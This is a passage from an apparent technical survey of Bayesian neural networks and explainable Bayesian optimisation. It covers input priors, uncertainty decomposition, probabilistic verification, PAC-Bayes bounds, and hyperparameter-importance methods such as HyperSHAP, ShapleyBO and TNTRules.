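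Deep ensembles avoid the problem because weight decay acts on each of their networks. Dropout and mean-field variational inference can also give better predictions on shifted data than Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, even though they approximate the posterior less faithfully. A cold posterior with T = 1/100 helped with some kinds of noise but made other cases worse.

The sampled networks would probably disagree more on an image with bright corners, and a user could take the higher uncertainty as a warning. But the predictions still get worse because of the prior. Under N(0, 1), a corner pixel is as likely to matter as a pixel in the middle of the digit, which few people would accept if it were stated plainly.

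Izmailov and colleagues therefore propose a prior called EmpCov for the first layer. It gives the weights into each unit the covariance αΣ + εI, where Σ is the covariance of the training inputs, α sets the overall scale, I is the identity matrix and ε is a small constant. A pixel that never varies contributes nothing to Σ, so its weight has a prior variance of ε. With ε = 0.0001, the noise in the example falls from 5 to 0.05. The prior uses the training images but not their labels.

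The EmpCov prior made Bayesian networks much more accurate on shifted data, often as accurate as ensembles, but they were still worse than an ordinary network on CIFAR-10 images with altered contrast. EmpCov did little by itself for a convolutional network on MNIST, which needed a second prior designed for that case. EmpCov also applies only to the first layer, and hidden units that always output zero in training can cause the same problem deeper in the network.

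This remedy may also make the network's uncertainty a less reliable warning. Once the prior makes the corner pixels irrelevant, all the sampled networks ignore a bright corner, so they won't disagree about an image that is clearly unusual.

### Why an unfamiliar input can get low uncertainty

*On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks* (D'Angelo and Henning, 2021) argues that Bayes' rule does not guarantee that sampled networks will agree near the training data and disagree elsewhere, as many researchers had assumed. Its example is a model with only two candidate functions, which give different outputs for every input. Once the data rule out one of them, the model has no epistemic uncertainty about any input, even one very unlike the training data.

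The one-weight model has a milder version of the problem. After its one observation, at x = 1, its epistemic variance at x is x²/2. This is 0.5 at the observation but only 0.005 at x = 0.1, where there are no data. The variance is low there because every function in the model is a line through the origin.

The kernel determines whether uncertainty rises away from the data. With exp(−|x − x′|²/2), the variance returns to its prior value of 1 far from any measurement, so high variance is a natural warning that an input is far from the data. The kernel of the infinite ReLU network from earlier depends on the angle between inputs. If that network has no constant terms, an exact measurement for one image also determines the output for a copy ten times as bright, with zero uncertainty.

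D'Angelo and Henning found similar patterns in finite networks sampled with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. They also trained an infinite ReLU network to tell pairs of handwritten digits apart. The most uncertain test digit had a much higher uncertainty than the least uncertain picture of clothing, so no threshold would separate the digits from the clothing perfectly.

A prior that improves generalisation may also make uncertainty a worse warning of unfamiliar inputs. On data from a repeating pattern, a kernel for periodic functions had about half the test error of the standard kernel (0.014 against 0.029), but its uncertainty stayed low far outside the training range. This confidence is justified if the pattern continues. The posterior measures how uncertain the answer is, not whether the input resembles the training data.

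### Overconfidence between clusters of data

An approximation can give low uncertainty where the exact posterior would give high uncertainty. Foong, Burt and colleagues (2019), in *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks*, studied ReLU networks with one hidden layer and training data in two separate clusters. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo gave much higher uncertainty in the gap between the clusters than inside them. Mean-field variational inference and dropout gave no more uncertainty in the gap than near the data.

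They proved that no choice of prior or training method can fix this. For dropout, the argument has three steps:

1. The incoming weights are fixed and the output weights vary independently, so the variance of the output is a sum with one term for each hidden unit.
2. Each term is a constant times max(0, aⱼ(x))², where aⱼ(x) is the unit's input, a linear function of x. Plotted against x, the term is flat on one side and curves upwards on the other.
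3. A sum of such curves can't have a peak in the middle. Between any two points, the variance is therefore never higher than at the worse of them.

If the variance is 0.01 at x = −1 and at x = 1, dropout can't give a variance above 0.01 at x = 0. Mean-field inference can give at most 0.02, the sum of the two. Correlations between the weights could produce a higher variance between the two points, but both methods ignore them.

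Networks with at least two hidden layers can in principle produce any pattern of variance, even under these approximations. In practice, Foong and colleagues found that variational inference in deeper networks often produced similarly overconfident solutions. Gaps between clusters are common in data with few inputs, such as measurements from scattered weather stations. Someone who used such a network as the surrogate model in hyperparameter tuning might never explore the gap between two groups of trials.

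### Inputs designed to fool the network

An adversarial input is one altered slightly, often invisibly, to make a network give a wrong answer. Early studies suggested that Bayesian networks resist such changes. Pang, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks Against Different Types of Attacks*, reported much higher robustness, but against inputs designed to fool an ordinary network. *On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks* (2022) supported the claim with a theoretical argument that holds in the limit of infinite data.

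Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024), in *Attacking Bayes*, accept that theory but reject the practical claim. They reviewed the code behind several earlier studies and found mistakes. Once they corrected these, the evidence for special robustness disappeared. They also tested networks on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, using Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and three approximations, and fairly simple attacks defeated every network.

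High uncertainty didn't expose the altered inputs either. In some tests, the attacks also made networks reject ordinary images as unfamiliar. Low uncertainty is therefore not reliable evidence that nobody has tampered with an input. Guaranteeing that no small change can alter a prediction requires separate methods, which the next section covers.

### Can the two kinds of uncertainty be separated?

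A user would like to know whether a doubtful prediction comes from an ambiguous input or from a lack of training data, since more data would help only in the second case. The standard formula, which *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) describes, uses entropy, a measure of how spread out a set of probabilities is:

- Total uncertainty is the entropy of the average prediction.
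- Aleatoric uncertainty is the average entropy of the sampled networks' own predictions.
- Epistemic uncertainty is the difference between the two, and measures how much the networks disagree.

With two classes, A and B, entropy runs from 0 for a certain prediction to 0.69 for an even split. The formula gives these values for four sets of sampled networks:

| Probability that the networks give to A | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
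|---|---|---|---|
| 50% from every network | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| 100% from half of them, 0% from the others | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Every value from 0% to 100%, equally often | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.19 |
| 100% from four networks, 99% from a fifth | 0.0144 | 0.0112 | 0.0032 |

The first two rows are as hoped. In the third row, the networks leave every probability equally plausible, which is close to complete ignorance, but the epistemic value is low. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) credits Wimmer and colleagues with showing in 2023 that this measure isn't highest under complete ignorance.

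The fourth row illustrates a limit described by Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues (2026) in *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition*. Only one network's prediction is uncertain, but the formula counts most of the uncertainty as aleatoric. They proved that, with two classes, no five networks' predictions with the same total uncertainty could have a smaller aleatoric part. With N networks, this limit applies only when the aleatoric value is below 0.69/N, which is 0.14 for five networks. Larger models make more predictions in this range because they are more confident. The epistemic share fell to about 20% for the largest networks in the study, but using more networks raised it again.

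The two values also tend to rise and fall together in real networks. *Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents* (2025), a position paper, describes an ImageNet ensemble in which they were almost perfectly correlated. The aleatoric and epistemic values were about equally good at detecting unfamiliar images and at predicting where human labellers disagreed.

Hofman and colleagues tested whether epistemic uncertainty is a better guide than total uncertainty to which examples to label next, as the theory suggests. On one artificial dataset, an ensemble averaged 78% accuracy over the course of labelling with examples chosen by epistemic uncertainty, and 86% with examples chosen by total uncertainty. An ordinary network reached 88% with randomly chosen examples. On CIFAR-10, the two measures worked equally well for the ensemble.

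This evidence counts against the formula more than against the distinction itself. *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) estimates epistemic uncertainty from disagreement in an ensemble and aleatoric uncertainty from a separately learned measure of ambiguity. In its tests, the epistemic estimate tracked prediction errors and the aleatoric estimate tracked ambiguous inputs. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) concludes that the standard quantities can be poor estimates of what people say they measure, but can still help in choosing data.

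### Which features cause the uncertainty?

A user can't tell from a single uncertainty score which parts of the input to check. Attribution methods divide the score among the input's features, such as the pixels of an image. This is simple arithmetic in a linear model with independent weights. Suppose the output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the weights have posterior variances of 0.01 and 0.5, and the input is (3, 1). The first feature contributes 3² × 0.01 = 0.09 to the output's variance, and the second contributes 1² × 0.5 = 0.5. The second feature therefore accounts for about 85% of the variance, although the first has the larger value.

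For a neural network, researchers adapt attribution methods, which produce heatmaps of predictions, to explain the uncertainty instead. *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story* (2026) describes how they test the results by blurring or replacing the highest-scoring features first and checking whether the uncertainty changes as expected. For the digits with bright corners, a good attribution method would highlight the corner pixels, and a person could see at once that these shouldn't matter.

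CLUE, a method from *Getting a CLUE* (2020), instead looks for a change to the input that would make the network more certain. If a handwritten digit could be a 4 or a 9, for example, the method might close the gap at the top. It works as follows:

1. Train a generative model, which learns to produce realistic inputs from a short list of numbers.
2. Find the list of numbers that corresponds to the uncertain input.
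3. Adjust these numbers to lower the Bayesian network's uncertainty while keeping the result close to the original input.
4. Show the user the difference between the original and the adjusted input.

In a user study, people predicted a model's behaviour better after seeing these explanations. Different changes may remove the same uncertainty, so *δ-CLUE* (2021) extends the method to produce a varied set of them.

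CLUE's explanations depend on the generative model as well as the Bayesian network, so they never include a change that the generative model can't produce. Neither approach can correct a misleading score. If dropout gives low uncertainty in a gap between two clusters of data, the user sees no high score and has no reason to ask for an explanation.

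## What can be proved or tested about a Bayesian neural network?

For a small network, a computer can prove a lower bound on the posterior probability that the weights obey a stated rule. This stops working as networks grow, and the bound applies to the approximate posterior, which may be far from the exact one. Other methods test the prior, the likelihood or the inference. PAC-Bayes bounds limit the average error on new data even if the prior is false.

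### Proving a property for a box of weights

A specification pairs a set of inputs with a set of acceptable outputs. For a digit classifier, the inputs might be every image that differs from a certain picture of a 7 by at most 0.01 in each pixel, and an output is acceptable if 7 gets the highest score. An ordinary network either meets the specification or doesn't, whereas a Bayesian network meets it with a probability equal to the posterior probability of drawing weights that give an acceptable output for every input in the set.

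Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues (2020), in *Probabilistic Safety for Bayesian Neural Networks*, compute a lower bound on this probability:

1. Draw a setting of the weights from the approximate posterior and build a box around it, which gives each weight an interval.
2. Pass the input intervals and the weight intervals through the network with interval arithmetic. At each layer, this gives a lowest and highest value that no unit can go beyond.
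3. Keep the box if the final interval contains only acceptable outputs. Every network in the box then meets the specification.
4. Repeat with more boxes and add up the posterior probabilities of those kept, counting any overlap once.

In the mean-field posterior from earlier for the two-weight network f(x) = uvx, u and v are independent, each with mean 1.41 and standard deviation 0.07. The specification requires the output to stay between 1 and 3 for every x from 0.9 to 1.1. A box that extends three standard deviations either side of the mean covers values of u and v from 1.20 to 1.62. The lowest possible output is then about 1.3 and the highest about 2.9, so all the weights in the box meet the specification. The box contains 0.9973² ≈ 99.5% of the posterior probability, which is the certified lower bound. With four standard deviations, the highest output is about 3.2, so the box fails and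 adds nothing to the bound.

### Certificates for image classifiers

Wicker and colleagues reported high probabilities for an aircraft collision-avoidance network and for digit classifiers, the largest with over a million weights. Batten, Hosseini and Lomuscio (2024), in *Tight Verification of Probabilistic Robustness in Bayesian Neural Networks*, found a mistake in the code that made the published values too high. Suppose two separate boxes each give weight u an interval with probability 0.4 and weight v an interval with probability 0.4. Together the boxes contain 0.16 + 0.16 = 0.32 of the posterior. The code instead added the probabilities for each weight and then multiplied the sums, which gives 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. This wrongly includes combinations of u from one box and v from the other, which nobody had checked.

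Batten and colleagues corrected the code and also improved the method. Their program enlarges each box until the check fails, and uses gradients to extend it further in directions that are unlikely to break the specification. These are the average certified probabilities for MNIST digits:

| Hidden layers | Weights (approx.) | Largest pixel change | Fixed boxes, corrected | Growing boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
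| 2 of 50 units | 42,000 | 0.01 | 58.6% | 71.8% |
| 1 of 128 | 102,000 | 0.025 | 26.0% | 58.4% |
| 1 of 512 | 407,000 | 0.025 | 10.0% | 37.3% |
| 2 of 512 | 670,000 | 0.001 | 22.0% | 26.1% |
| 2 of 1,024 | 1.9 million | 0.001 | 0% | 0% |

A result of 0% means that the method could certify nothing for the largest network, which may still be safe. The successes are also modest. A pixel change of 0.001 is about a quarter of one brightness step in an ordinary image file, which is 0.0039 when pixel values run from 0 to 1. All the networks in the table except the smallest had posterior standard deviations of about 0.00001 per weight, so they were nearly ordinary networks with fixed weights. For CIFAR-10, Batten and colleagues certified 35.6% for a network with only its last three layers Bayesian, and their table lists the pixel change as zero.

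### Why large networks defeat the method

A box contains a network only if every weight is inside its interval. If each of 1,000 independent weights has a 0.999 probability of being inside, the probability that they all are is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.37. With 10,000 weights, it is about 0.00005. Adding boxes doesn't solve this, because the number needed grows exponentially with the number of weights.

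The alternative is to use wider boxes. To contain half the posterior, a box must extend about 3.4 standard deviations each way for 1,000 weights and about 5 for a million. But interval arithmetic allows every weight to take its worst value at once. Suppose a unit computes a weighted sum of 1,000 inputs, each equal to 1, and each weight has a standard deviation of 0.01. Random variation typically moves the sum by about 0.3, but a box extending five standard deviations each way allows it to move by 50. The final interval is then so wide that almost no specification passes.

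The same arithmetic casts doubt on the most impressive published results. *Adversarial Robustness Certification for Bayesian Neural Networks* (Wicker, Patane and colleagues, 2023) divides the inputs of a 40-network collision-avoidance system into 1.8 million regions and reports that 74% of them are safe with probability above 98%. The paper describes using five boxes of 2.5 standard deviations for each region. Each network has over 1,000 weights, so one box contains at most about four millionths of the posterior, and five boxes can't contain 98% of it.

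They also reported certificates for 54% of the images tested with a traffic-sign classifier of 471,000 weights, using three boxes. The mismatch there is far greater. Either the settings differed from the description or the probabilities are wrong. Batten and colleagues examined only the code from 2020. Even if the traffic-sign result is correct, the classifier was only 72% accurate after training designed to make it certifiable. With ordinary training it was 98% accurate, but no image could be certified.

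### Bounding the average, or sampling

*BNN-DP* (2023) bounds the network's mean prediction without using boxes of weights. If a unit's inputs are fixed and its weights are Gaussian, its weighted sum is also Gaussian, so a formula can average over all its weights. The method repeats this averaging backwards through the layers and covers the whole approximate posterior. Another method, which left out weights beyond three standard deviations, covered only 0.1% of the posterior for a network with two layers of 48 units.

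The certified changes are still small. On MNIST, the average was 0.015 for networks with one layer of 64 units and 0.0032 for networks with three. For small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, the average was at most 0.00011, less than a thirtieth of one step of pixel brightness.

A statistical guarantee is easier to get. *Statistical Guarantees for the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks* (2019) draws networks from the posterior and checks each one with tools made for ordinary networks. By a standard bound, 738 draws are enough to estimate the share of networks that are safe to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence, however many weights the networks have. The method still has to check each drawn network for every input in the set, which is hard for large networks.

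Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Risk-Averse Certification of Bayesian Neural Networks*, sample the inputs as well, which is fast but can't rule out a deliberately chosen bad input. They also look at the worst cases separately. On noisy Fashion-MNIST images, they subtracted the probability of the correct class from that of the most probable wrong class. The difference averaged −0.19 over all cases, so the network favoured the correct class on average, but it averaged 0.89 over the worst quarter, where the network was confidently wrong.

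### A certificate for the wrong posterior

A correct proof about the approximate posterior can be misleading about the exact posterior. For example, mean-field inference and dropout can underestimate the uncertainty between two clusters of data. Suppose the output there is normally distributed with the same mean under both posteriors, but with a standard deviation of 0.1 under the approximation and 1 under the exact posterior. The specification that the output stays within 0.3 of the mean then holds with probability 99.7% under the approximation and 24% under the exact posterior.

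The certificate applies to the system people will use if that system draws its weights from the approximate posterior. It doesn't show that someone who accepts the prior, the likelihood and the data should be 99.7% sure of the output.

### The evidence as a test of the whole model

The evidence, or marginal likelihood, p(D) = ∫ p(D | w) p(w) dw, tests the prior and the likelihood together. For a network, the Laplace approximation gives

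log p(D) ≈ log p(D | ŵ) + log p(ŵ) + (d/2) log 2π − ½ log det H

where ŵ is the most probable setting of the d weights and H is the Hessian there. In the one-weight example with the N(0, 1) prior, this gives 0.104, the exact value. To choose a prior variance, an analyst can compute the evidence for several values and keep the one with the highest.

But the prior with the highest evidence may not predict best. The evidence can also be written as a product of predictions, p(y₁) p(y₂ | y₁) p(y₃ | y₁, y₂) and so on, which includes predictions made when the model had seen almost no data. Suppose the true slope is 2 and we have 100 observations at x = 1 that average 2. The prior N(0, 1) has 137 times as much evidence as the vague prior N(0, 1,000,000). But the posterior mean is 1.98 under N(0, 1) and 2.00 under the vague prior, so the vague prior now predicts slightly better. Its evidence is lower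 because its early predictions were worse, which doesn't affect how well it predicts new data.

Lotfi and colleagues (2022) made this argument in *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization*. They found that, across network designs, the evidence can even be negatively correlated with accuracy on new data. As a partial remedy, they leave out the early terms and score only the predictions made after the model has seen part of the data. In the example, leaving out the terms for the first 50 observations almost eliminates the difference between the priors.

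### PAC-Bayes bounds

A PAC-Bayes bound (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") limits the error on new data without assuming that the prior is true. One common version is

R(q) ≤ R̂(q) + √[(KL(q, p) + ln(2√n/δ)) / (2n)]

- q is any distribution over the weights, such as an approximate posterior.
- R(q) is the expected error rate on new data of a network drawn at random from q, and R̂(q) is its error rate on the n training examples.
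- p is the prior, and KL(q, p) is the divergence of q from it.
- δ is the accepted chance that the training data are so unusual that the bound fails.

The bound requires that training and new examples are independent draws from the same source, and that p doesn't depend on these n examples. A bad prior makes the divergence large, which weakens the bound but doesn't invalidate it. A majority vote of networks drawn from q has at most twice the error R(q).

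With n = 50,000, δ = 0.05, a training error of 2% and a divergence of 5,000, the error on new data is at most 24%. Large networks easily exceed that divergence. Under the prior N(0, 1), a weight near zero with a posterior standard deviation of 0.01 adds about 4.1 to the divergence. A million such weights raise the bound above 600%, which is useless.

Some of the tightest bounds for real image classifiers come from another 2022 paper by Lotfi and colleagues, *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*. They compressed each network into a short description. On CIFAR-10, they proved that the error was at most about 58% with a prior fixed in advance, and about 17% with a prior fitted to part of the training data. For ImageNet, the figures were about 94% and 41%.

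A test set still gives a tighter guarantee than a PAC-Bayes bound. With 10,000 fresh examples, the true error is at most 1.2 percentage points above the measured error, with 95% confidence. PAC-Bayes bounds are more useful when every example is needed for training, or when studying why networks generalise. *Generalization Certificates for Adversarially Robust Bayesian Linear Regression* (2025) extends them to inputs that an attacker has altered, but only for linear models.

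### Locating an error

Simulation-based calibration, which Talts and colleagues proposed in 2018, tests the inference alone:

1. Draw a setting of the weights from the prior and use it to simulate a dataset.
2. Run the inference method on this dataset and draw 99 samples from the resulting posterior.
3. Record the rank of the true value among the samples.
4. Repeat many times. If the inference is correct, all 100 ranks are equally likely.

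If the posterior is too narrow, the true value ranks too often near the top or bottom of the posterior samples. For a neural network, it makes more sense to rank a prediction than a weight, because hidden units are interchangeable.

The test can't detect a false prior or likelihood, because it uses both to generate the data. It also passes a method that ignores the data and returns the prior. Each repetition needs a complete run of the inference, so the test is impractical for slow methods such as Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on large networks.

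In a posterior predictive check, the analyst draws weights from the posterior, simulates new outputs for the same inputs and compares them with the observed outputs. In the one-weight model, the observation y = 20 gave the posterior N(10, 1/2). Outputs simulated from this posterior follow N(10, 1.5), so the observation is more than eight standard deviations from their mean.

To see which errors each test detects, suppose again that 100 observations at x = 1 average 2, with a variance of 1. The table introduces one mistake at a time into an otherwise correct analysis with the prior N(0, 1):

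| Mistake | Calibration test: true values outside the 95% interval | Predictive check on the real data |
|---|---|---|
| Prior far too tight, N(0, 1/400) | 5%, passes | Fails: the observed average is 15 standard deviations too high |
| Likelihood assumes a noise variance of 4 | 5%, passes | Fails: the simulated data are much too spread out |
| Inference halves the posterior's standard deviation | 33%, fails | Passes |

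The predictive check can also detect bad inference, but only if the resulting predictions fit the data poorly. Whether it detects a problem depends on which quantities the analyst compares, since the average alone would not have revealed the wrong noise variance. A flexible network can reproduce its training data and still be wrong elsewhere, so a check on held-out data is more demanding. If the inference has passed the calibration test, a failed predictive check suggests a problem with the prior or the likelihood. A prior predictive check, which needs no inference, can then help to distinguish between them.

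## Can people see why Bayesian optimisation chose a setting?

People can check the calculation behind every choice Bayesian optimisation makes, but with more than a few hyperparameters, they need a summary to understand it. The available summaries describe the surrogate model, which can be wrong in regions the search has hardly visited.

The program keeps a list of all its trials and their results. For any untried setting, it can also print the surrogate's predicted error, the standard deviation and the acquisition score. For setting B in the earlier example, these numbers were 0.21, 0.05 and 0.0153, and the program tried B because its score was higher than A's.

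It is harder to see where the 0.21 came from. A Gaussian process computes it as a weighted combination of all past results, with weights that depend on distances along every hyperparameter. For two hyperparameters, a coloured map shows the whole surrogate. Ten hyperparameters with just ten values each have ten billion possible settings. They form 45 pairs, and a map of one pair shows the surrogate only at fixed values of the other eight.

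### Which hyperparameters matter?

Hutter, Hoos and Leyton-Brown introduced a widely used measure of hyperparameter importance in 2014. It works as follows:

1. Fit a random forest to the results of the search.
2. For each value of one hyperparameter, such as the learning rate, average the predicted error over all values of the others.
3. Compute how much this average varies across the learning rate's range, and divide it by the total variance of the predictions.

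The result is the share of the variance that the learning rate explains by itself. The same method, functional ANOVA, also gives a share to each combination of hyperparameters.

A hyperparameter can have a large share of the importance even if tuning it would help little. *HyperSHAP* (Wever, Muschalik and colleagues, 2025) shows this with a simple example. Suppose one hyperparameter has two possible values and another has ten. Each has one best value, which adds a point of accuracy, and the default setting uses neither. The variances in accuracy are 0.25 and 0.09, so the first hyperparameter gets 74% of the importance and the second 26%, although tuning either one gains one point. If the defaults were already the best values, tuning would gain nothing, but the shares would stay the same.

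HyperSHAP measures the gain from tuning instead. For every subset of the hyperparameters, it finds the best accuracy that tuning only that subset can reach, with the others left at their defaults. It then divides the total gain among the hyperparameters using Shapley values, which average each one's contribution over every order in which they could be added. Suppose the default accuracy is 70%, tuning either the learning rate or the momentum raises it to 74%, and tuning both raises it to 75%. Each then gets 2.5 of the five points gained. The two gains overlap, so tuning both adds three points less than the sum of the separate gains.

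Ten hyperparameters have 1,024 subsets, and each subset would need its own search. HyperSHAP therefore usually runs these searches on a surrogate model, which takes little computation, but the results carry over the surrogate's errors.

Wever and colleagues applied the method to recorded results for a transformer language model. When they compared the tuned setting with the default, nearly all the improvement came from the initial learning rate. But momentum was equally important by their measure of potential gains, and the two gains overlapped, so the search could have achieved a similar improvement by tuning momentum instead. An engineer who saw only the first comparison might have concluded that momentum didn't matter.

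To test usefulness, new searches were run over only the two hyperparameters that either HyperSHAP or functional ANOVA ranked as most important. The searches using HyperSHAP's choice reached clearly better results than those using functional ANOVA's.

They also examined the surrogate of SMAC, a popular Bayesian optimisation program, during a search of about 6,000 trials. The surrogate identified the most important hyperparameters early but needed many more trials to learn how they interact. A search that trains large networks may have only 50 trials, so an engineer should be cautious about any interactions its surrogate appears to show.

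*Dynamic Hyperparameter Importance for Efficient Multi-Objective Optimization* (2026) uses these scores to guide the search as it runs. The program calculates which hyperparameters matter most and fixes the rest at their values in the best setting so far. Each time it chooses which to fix, it considers all the hyperparameters again, so an early mistake doesn't permanently exclude one.

### How does the error change with one hyperparameter?

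A partial dependence plot draws the average from step 2 above as a curve, so it shows whether a higher learning rate is better or worse, which an importance score doesn't. In *Explaining Hyperparameter Optimization via Partial Dependence Plots*, Moosbauer, Herbinger and colleagues (2021) warn that the curve can mislead after Bayesian optimisation, because the search runs most of its trials in promising regions. The surrogate has little data elsewhere, but the average weights every region equally.

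Suppose the search has explored only a tenth of the combinations of the other hyperparameters. In that tenth, the error reliably falls by 0.05 as the network gets wider. In the other nine tenths, the surrogate has almost no data and wrongly predicts a rise of 0.01. The average change is 0.1 × (−0.05) + 0.9 × 0.01 = +0.004, so the plot shows the error rising with width, even though it falls in the only region with good data.

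Moosbauer and colleagues found a real case of this when they tuned a network for a dataset called shuttle. The plot showed the error increasing with the maximum number of units per layer, while the true average decreased. (Their "true" curves came from a model fitted to 2,000 randomly chosen settings, since training a network for every point would have taken too long.)

Moosbauer and colleagues proposed two remedies. One is to draw a confidence band around the curve. The surrogate gives a variance for each prediction in the average, and the band uses the mean of these variances. The resulting band is never narrower than one calculated exactly under the same surrogate, but they found this method less sensitive to a badly chosen kernel.

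The other remedy is to split the settings into regions and draw a separate plot for each. The program looks for a rule, such as "weight decay below 0.01", that best divides the settings into groups with similar patterns of uncertainty, and then splits those regions again. The engineer can concentrate on the region that contains the best setting found.

In tests on 35 datasets, with 200 trials per search, six splits made the band in this region 31% to 52% narrower on average, depending on the hyperparameter. Near the best setting, it was 51% to 62% narrower. The regional plots also matched the true curves better on average. But on an artificial function, a search that explored very little sometimes gave misleading regional plots too. With three or five hyperparameters, three splits narrowed the band by about a third, but the true curve became slightly less probable under the plot because the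 band was now too narrow.

### Searching for a good explanation as well as a good setting

Splitting the settings can't supply data that the search never collected, so Moosbauer, Casalicchio and colleagues changed the search itself in *Improving Accuracy of Interpretability Measures in Hyperparameter Optimization via Bayesian Algorithm Execution* (2022). Their method, BOBAX, uses expected improvement for every other trial and, for the trials in between, picks the setting whose result would reveal most about the partial dependence plots.

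The program scores a setting for this purpose by calculating how much more predictable the setting's result would be if all the values used to draw the plots were known. If the result's standard deviation would fall from 0.05 to 0.01, the score is ln(0.05/0.01) ≈ 1.6. If it would stay at 0.05, the score is zero, because a result unrelated to those values can't help estimate them.

An adaptive version stops these extra trials once the confidence bands are narrow enough, and spends the rest of the budget on finding a better setting. The researchers tested it on a neural network with 15 datasets and 30 runs for each, and asked for bands of ±1.5 percentage points of accuracy:

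| Method | Trials until the bands were narrow enough | Final error of the plots (relative) | Final error of the tuned network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random search | 14.9 | 0.49 | 22.6% |
| Ordinary Bayesian optimisation | 22.6 | 0.57 | 19.4% |
| Plot information only | 9.9 | 0.51 | 24.0% |
| Adaptive BOBAX | 11.6 | 0.52 | 19.9% |

The adaptive method needed about half as many trials as ordinary Bayesian optimisation to reach the required precision, but the tuned network's error was about half a percentage point higher. The final plots were only slightly better, so the main benefit is that an engineer can use them earlier. Choosing a trial for its information added a few seconds to a few minutes of computation, which matters little when each trial trains a large network.

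The loss in performance was more noticeable on five artificial functions, where the non-adaptive version ended with about four times the regret of ordinary Bayesian optimisation, and random search with about 950 times. Moosbauer and colleagues describe the loss as not relevant in practice, which is reasonable for a first exploration of a new problem but less so when half a percentage point of accuracy is valuable.

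### Why this setting and not another?

Importance scores and plots describe the whole search. To explain a single proposal, an engineer can apply Shapley values to the acquisition score, an idea from Croppi's 2021 thesis on hyperparameter tuning. Rodemann, Croppi and colleagues developed this idea into a method called ShapleyBO in *Explaining Bayesian Optimization by Shapley Values Facilitates Human-AI Collaboration* (2024).

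Take setting B again, and let the score be the lower confidence bound m − s, where lower is better. The program fixes some of B's values, averages over the possible values of the others, and gets, for example:

| Fixed at B's value | Mean error m | Standard deviation s | Score m − s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.40 | 0.03 | 0.37 |
| Learning rate | 0.25 | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| Weight decay | 0.38 | 0.05 | 0.33 |
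| Both | 0.21 | 0.05 | 0.16 |

Fixing the learning rate changes the score by −0.15 if done before fixing the weight decay and by −0.17 if done after, so its Shapley value is the average, −0.16. The weight decay has a Shapley value of −0.05. Together, the two values account for the whole difference between 0.37 and 0.16.

Because the score is a difference, the method can also divide each contribution into a part from the predicted error and a part from the uncertainty. The learning rate's −0.16 comes entirely from the predicted error, while the uncertainty contributes −0.02 of the weight decay's −0.05. An engineer can conclude that the program chose this learning rate for its low predicted error, and this weight decay partly to reduce uncertainty about its effect. Expected improvement isn't a sum of this kind, so it can't be divided as cleanly.

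Rodemann and colleagues tested the method on an artificial function whose four inputs differ in strength by known amounts, and the method ranked their contributions correctly. In searches that strongly favoured exploration, the main reason for a proposal shifted from uncertainty to predicted error as trials accumulated.

### Turning the surrogate into rules

Some users never watch the search and receive only its recommendation. Chakraborty, Wirth and Seifert (2025), in *Explainable Bayesian Optimization*, developed TNTRules, short for "tune-no-tune rules", for engineers who adjust physical systems such as engines, and also tested it on neural networks. The method has five steps:

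1. Draw settings evenly from the whole search space and record the surrogate's prediction and standard deviation for each.
2. Group similar settings into clusters, and keep clusters apart if merging them would mix very different predictions.
3. Turn each cluster into a rule. The "if" part gives a range for every hyperparameter, and the "then" part gives a range for the result.
4. Rank the rules, mainly by how likely they are to contain a good setting, and discard the rest.
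5. For a chosen rule, mark which hyperparameters to leave alone and which are worth adjusting, and by how much.

An engineer can follow the advice given for one small network without knowing what a Gaussian process is. The advice was to leave the optimiser, activation function, number of neurons and stopping rule unchanged, try a batch size other than 64, and adjust the number of passes through the data between 19 and 49.

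Chakraborty and colleagues measured how often the surrogate's prediction was inside the range that a rule gave:

| Network | Data | Hyperparameters | Rules | Predictions inside the range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small fully connected network | House prices | 6 | 22 | 82% |
| Small fully connected network | MNIST | 6 | 23 | 85% |
| ResNet | MNIST | 6 | 3 | 100% |
| ResNet | CIFAR-10 | 6 | 12 | 100% |
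| Xception, a convolutional network | MNIST | 11 | 4 | 100% |
| Xception, a convolutional network | CIFAR-10 | 11 | 5 | 81% |

The rules are short enough to read even with 11 hyperparameters. They were also more accurate than those from three other methods in almost every case. In the last row, a competing method reached 84%, but it needed 977 rules. However, the accuracy figures don't penalise wide ranges, so a rule that predicted an accuracy between 0% and 100% would always count as correct.

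The figures also compare the rules with the surrogate's predictions, not with results from trained networks. Drawing settings evenly in step 1 doesn't remove the sampling bias, because the surrogate was still fitted to the search's own trials.

### Overruling the optimiser

Some programs let experts act on such explanations during the search. *Efficient and Principled Scientific Discovery through Bayesian Optimization* (2026) describes a procedure in which the program presents the highest-scoring candidates to an expert, who picks one or replaces them all with another setting. *Human-in-the-Loop Meta Bayesian Optimization for Fusion Energy and Scientific Applications* (2026) presents a program that shows each candidate's predicted result, uncertainty and acquisition score, along with Shapley values and a second type of explanation called LIME. Experts can use these explanations to discard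 a candidate if the importance of its features contradicts what they know.

Rodemann and colleagues tested whether explanations improve these decisions. Their task was to adjust two settings on a soft robotic suit that supports the wearer's back, the amount of help with lifting and the amount with lowering. In an earlier study, 15 healthy people had worn the suit and repeatedly said which of two adjustments they preferred. The researchers used these answers to model each person's preferences, then simulated 40 sessions of ten trials per person.

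The person who could overrule the program was also simulated, by a second Bayesian optimiser that started with 90 observations to the main program's three. This simulated user compared the Shapley values of each proposal with those of its own proposals. If the balance between lifting and lowering differed by more than a factor of two, it substituted its own choice.

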